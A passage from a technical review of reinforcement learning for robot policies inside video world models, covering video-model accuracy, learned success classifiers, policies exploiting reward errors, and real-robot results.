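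2. They trained a video model on these runs to predict the next frames from recent frames and the robot's actions. They also trained classifiers to recognise success.
3. Starting from real images, the policy chose a short series of actions and the video model generated the frames that should follow. The policy chose its next actions from those frames, and so on until a classifier reported success or time ran out.
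4. They compared groups of eight such rollouts from the same start and made the actions in the successful ones more likely. They repeated steps 3 and 4 for 50 updates, with 512 rollouts per update, and collected no more data from the robot.

In step 4, each rollout's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the classifier also mislabels a failure as a success, all three have a weight of 1.29, so training reinforces the false success as strongly as the real ones.

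This procedure has no learned value function, so problems such as edge-of-reach states cannot arise. If imagined success exceeds real success, either the video model generated the wrong outcome (a dynamics error) or the classifier misclassified the generated video (a reward error).

### Replaying real actions in seven video models

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven video models in isolation. They gave each model the first image of a real recording and the exact actions that followed, then compared the generated video with the real one. The 335 recordings show human hands and two kinds of robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Those with a human operator last about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them fail. In one recording the gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

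The models predicted the arm much better than the object it was handling. Duan and colleagues scored from 0 to 100 how closely the predicted paths of the arm and the object matched their real paths. Over the first 30 seconds with the AgiBot G2 robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap, with both robots and with human hands. The actions largely determine where the arm goes, whereas an object's movement also depends on contact. *GroundedDream* attributes the gap to the usual training objective, which weights every part of the image equally, so the small area of contact that often decides success has little effect on training.

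The table shows results for the five models tested on the AgiBot G2. "Outcome" is the score for ending each attempt in the right physical state, such as a closed drawer. "Position" is a combined score for the arm and the object.

| Video model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full length | Position, first 30 s | Position, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
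| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

All five models got worse over longer videos, as expected from compounding error. GE-Sim 2.0 did best by far, but it had an advantage because several of the benchmark's researchers also built it and it had already been trained on an earlier AgiBot robot. On the other robot, YAM, its lead over the next-best model in the combined score fell from 19.9 points to 6.8.

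A video world model can follow the arm's movement correctly and still show the wrong outcome. In one drawer-pulling video, the generated movement scored 80.8 for position, but the drawer stayed open when the real robot had closed it. This matters for reinforcement learning because the reward usually depends on the outcome.

### Learning mostly from successes

*GroundedDream* linked overestimated success to training data with few failures. Such data is common because many robot recordings are demonstrations by people who know how to do the task. Suppose the object rises with the gripper in 95 of 100 recorded lifts, and the image doesn't give the model enough information to predict whether the fingers have a firm hold. A model that fits this data well will then show the object rising 95% of the time. That rate is accurate for the demonstrators but far too high for a policy that misses half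 its grasps.

In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the model on matched pairs of successes and failures to help it tell similar-looking outcomes apart. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds nearly successful runs to the training data and trains the model to predict the reward along with the video. However, including some failures in the data may not be enough. About 20% of the attempts in Duan and colleagues' AgiBot training data failed or were suboptimal, and models trained on that data still got many outcomes wrong.

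In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the bias without recording new failures. They altered recorded actions so that the gripper ended up somewhere else, and generated videos of the result. A classifier trained on human labels then scored the videos for visible faults, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, and they trained the video model to produce fewer faults. On 160 test cases with altered actions, the share of videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%. Three people judged these videos, so the model had not just learned to get good scores from the classifier. GE-Sim 2.0 had faults in 7.5% of the same cases without this training, so there are other ways to get a low rate.

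This approach can detect only events that look impossible. It would miss an error where the video shows a cup staying on the table but the real gripper would have held it, because a failed grasp looks plausible.

Li and colleagues also compared imagined and true success rates for four policies on three tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. A simulator supplied the true outcomes, and people judged the videos, which ruled out errors by a learned judge. For the comparison model, the line fitted to these rates was about nine points too high for a policy that never succeeds and about right for one that always succeeds. *GroundedDream* found the same pattern. The average error was 12.9 percentage points for the comparison model and 7.1 for Li and colleagues' model. Each of the 24 combinations had only about ten runs, so one run could change a success rate by about ten points.

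### Fooling the judge

Even if the video is right, the learned success classifier can be wrong. *WMPO* (2025) trains its classifier on short clips from real runs, labeling the last clip of a successful run as a success and all other clips as failures. An imagined run counts as a success if any of its clips scores above a threshold, so each clip is another chance to accept a failed run. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of clips, independently of one another, it would accept a failed run of 50 clips 39% of the time.

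Zhou and colleagues' classifiers use images from three cameras at a single moment, without the actions or any earlier frames. Once a classifier detects success, the reward is not withdrawn. A policy could therefore earn the reward if the object appears to be in the right place for one moment, even if the object then falls over.

Other systems use a vision-language model, a general network that answers questions about images, to judge whether a run succeeded. *VLAW* found that asking the model for a yes or no produced too many false successes, so it counts a run as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. The paper checked this rule on 40 hand-labelled runs, which is enough to show a large improvement but not to find rare mistakes that a policy could learn to repeat.

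*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained this way on a nut-fitting task. The vision-language model often marked the task as successful before the agent had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The failure resembles that of the VizDoom agent that learned to stop imaginary monsters from firing, except that here the fault was in the reward.

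Benchmarks can have the same weakness. *WorldOracle* also uses a vision-language model to score outcomes. To test this scoring, Duan and colleagues replaced 40 outcome images with earlier ones from the same recording, taken before the outcome happened. The outcome score fell by 68% on average, but with a perfect scorer it should have fallen close to zero. The model may therefore have accepted some outcomes that had not occurred, although it usually chose the same video as people did when comparing two.

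### How success rates can agree despite wrong videos

Zhou and colleagues report much better agreement between imagined and real results. They ran two policies for each of three tasks, with 120 runs per policy on the robot and 120 in the video model, starting from the same images. The imagined and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97 across the six task–policy pairs. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across a range of policies, with 20 real and 50 imagined runs for each. *WorldEval* (2025) also reports a strong correlation with results on real robots.

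This doesn't contradict *WorldOracle*, which checks whether each attempt ends as it did in reality. A success rate is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a policy succeeds in 60 of 120 real runs, a model could predict failure for 20 of the successes and success for 20 of the failures. It would be wrong about a third of the runs and still give the correct rate of 50%.

A correlation is also unaffected by any error that shifts or scales all the rates in the same way. *WorldGym* (2025) found that its model underestimated policies on actions like those in its training data but still ranked different policies correctly. The conditions also differed. Zhou and colleagues' model learned from runs of a policy on the same robot, whereas *WorldOracle* includes two-minute recordings that a model must continue from a single real image. The two studies also tested different video models,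 and Zhou and colleagues' may be more accurate.

With only six pairs, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.997 for the correlation. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but they came from only three tasks, and much of the correlation could reflect how hard each task is. For example, if the two policies really succeeded 27% and 33% of the time on a hard task, 57% and 63% on a medium one, and 87% and 93% on an easy one, a model that swapped the two figures within every task would also have a correlation of 0.97, even though it would rank the worse policy higher each time.

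Zhou and colleagues' model did better than that. They also report a rank correlation of 0.94. With six policy-task pairs and no ties, the model must have swapped only two neighbours in the ranking, so it ranked the two policies correctly on at least two of the three tasks. But with 120 runs, each success rate has a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a small difference between policies, either in the model or on the robot.

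### What optimisation can change

Zhou and colleagues measured this agreement before reinforcement learning, when the policies had not yet been selected for doing well in the video model. If the model shows a false success in 5% of such a policy's runs, it overestimates the success rate only slightly. But training reinforces those runs along with the real successes. If the false success depends on a movement the policy can repeat, such as closing the gripper just beside the object, the policy may come to rely on that movement. Its success rate in the model could then approach 100% while its real success rate falls.

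The video model also has to predict the results of less familiar actions as the policy changes. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulator. On a standard measure of how different two images look, the error for the main camera was 0.148 on held-out demonstrations and 0.206 when the policy varied its actions randomly to explore. The two tests used different clips, so the actions may not explain all of the increase.

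Adding independent exploration noise at every step makes the arm jitter, which the video model predicts poorly. Applying the same random shift to a whole series of actions reduced this problem by making the exploration smoother. It raised the final success rate from 74% to 92% on one simulated task and from 86% to 94% on another. Smoother exploration might also have helped in a perfect model, so these gains don't measure how much harm the prediction errors had done.

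*HaWMPO* (2026) instead lowers the reward of rollouts that appear unreliable. In simulation, this raised average success to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for *WMPO* and 48.7% for the starting policy. The best penalty strength varied between groups of tasks, as it did in offline learning.

An experimenter would have to repeat the comparison with the final policy to learn whether the agreement still holds after training. Zhou and colleagues tested their final policy on the robot but did not report a new correlation.

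### Gains on real robots

The real-world tests show that training in a world model can help despite the model's errors. In the table, *GroundedDream* and *WoVR+* use video models. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a policy with feedback from a world model. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) used six hours of data from a person operating the robot to train a model that predicts latent states.

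| Study | Real tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GroundedDream* | 4 | – | 20 points higher |
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| Tharwat and colleagues | 3 | 50–55% | 20 to 40 points higher |

*GroundedDream* gives the clearest evidence of how much model quality matters. It trained the same starting policy in two versions of a video model, before and after a correction that brought the generated videos closer to real recordings. Training in the uncorrected version raised real-world success by 8 points, and training in the corrected version raised it by 20, with 50 trials per task. The uncorrected model was still useful even though it overestimated success in other tests, but its errors seem to have prevented more than half of the possible gain.

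*WoVR+* raised success on all six tasks. Each task had only 20 trials, so the overall rise is more reliable than the figure for any one task. A simulated comparison suggests that the video model's remaining errors did limited harm. On two tasks, training in the video model raised success from about 71% and 73% to 92% and 94%. Training directly in the simulator, with no limit on practice, reached 95% and 99%, only three and five points higher.

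### Longer tasks

Zhou and colleagues also trained a policy to pack a phone, which takes about 70 seconds and has four stages: positioning the box, inserting the phone, handing over the lid and closing it. When the model generated the whole task from the first image, it increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. In one replay, an object drifted and disappeared.

They therefore started many short rollouts from real recordings of the beginning of each stage, with a separate judge for each stage. Janner and colleagues' short rollouts from recorded states are based on the same idea. Success on the robot rose from 30% to 75%, while training on complete imagined runs reached 50–55%. The gain also depended on practising all four stages equally often. When the researchers instead started rollouts from each stage only as often as complete runs reached it, success fell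 to 20%, because the policy usually failed to close the lid. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 50% and 55% is a single trial.

Dreamer 4, the large video-trained model from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, handles much longer tasks in Minecraft. It learned how the game responds to a player's actions from a small amount of video with recorded mouse and keyboard input, and most of the rest from video without such input. A policy trained inside it was the first to find diamonds using only recorded data, a task that can take more than 20,000 actions. The result shows that errors in generated video don't rule out learning long tasks, but Minecraft follows fixed rules, whereas a robot has to cope with friction and contact that its cameras may not show.

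### A model too inaccurate to optimise in

Tharwat and colleagues judged the video model A2World too inaccurate for training a policy on new tasks. A2World had learned from 2.1 million real-robot recordings and then from four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. To test it on other LIBERO tasks, they trained some policies to imitate demonstrations recorded in the simulator and others to imitate A2World's replays of the same demonstrations. The policies trained on the simulator recordings succeeded 74.9% of the time, and those trained on the replays succeeded 19.6% of the time. On the task groups A2World had already learned, the difference was only a few percentage points.

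The researchers concluded that a policy optimised inside A2World would exploit the model's errors instead of learning the new tasks, but they did not try this. Both sets of policies learned to imitate the same actions, so the test shows that A2World's images were misleading, but not that A2World would reward the wrong actions.

A2World still helped keep a policy from forgetting old tasks. Tharwat and colleagues taught the policy eight new tasks, one after another, in the simulator itself. Meanwhile, A2World generated scenes from earlier tasks, and training kept the policy's behaviour in those scenes close to what it had been. The policy lost an average of 8.3 points on tasks it had already learned, compared with 78.3 without this rehearsal. Rehearsal can work with a less accurate model because it doesn't reward the policy for what happens in the generated video, so training doesn't push the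 policy to exploit the model's errors.
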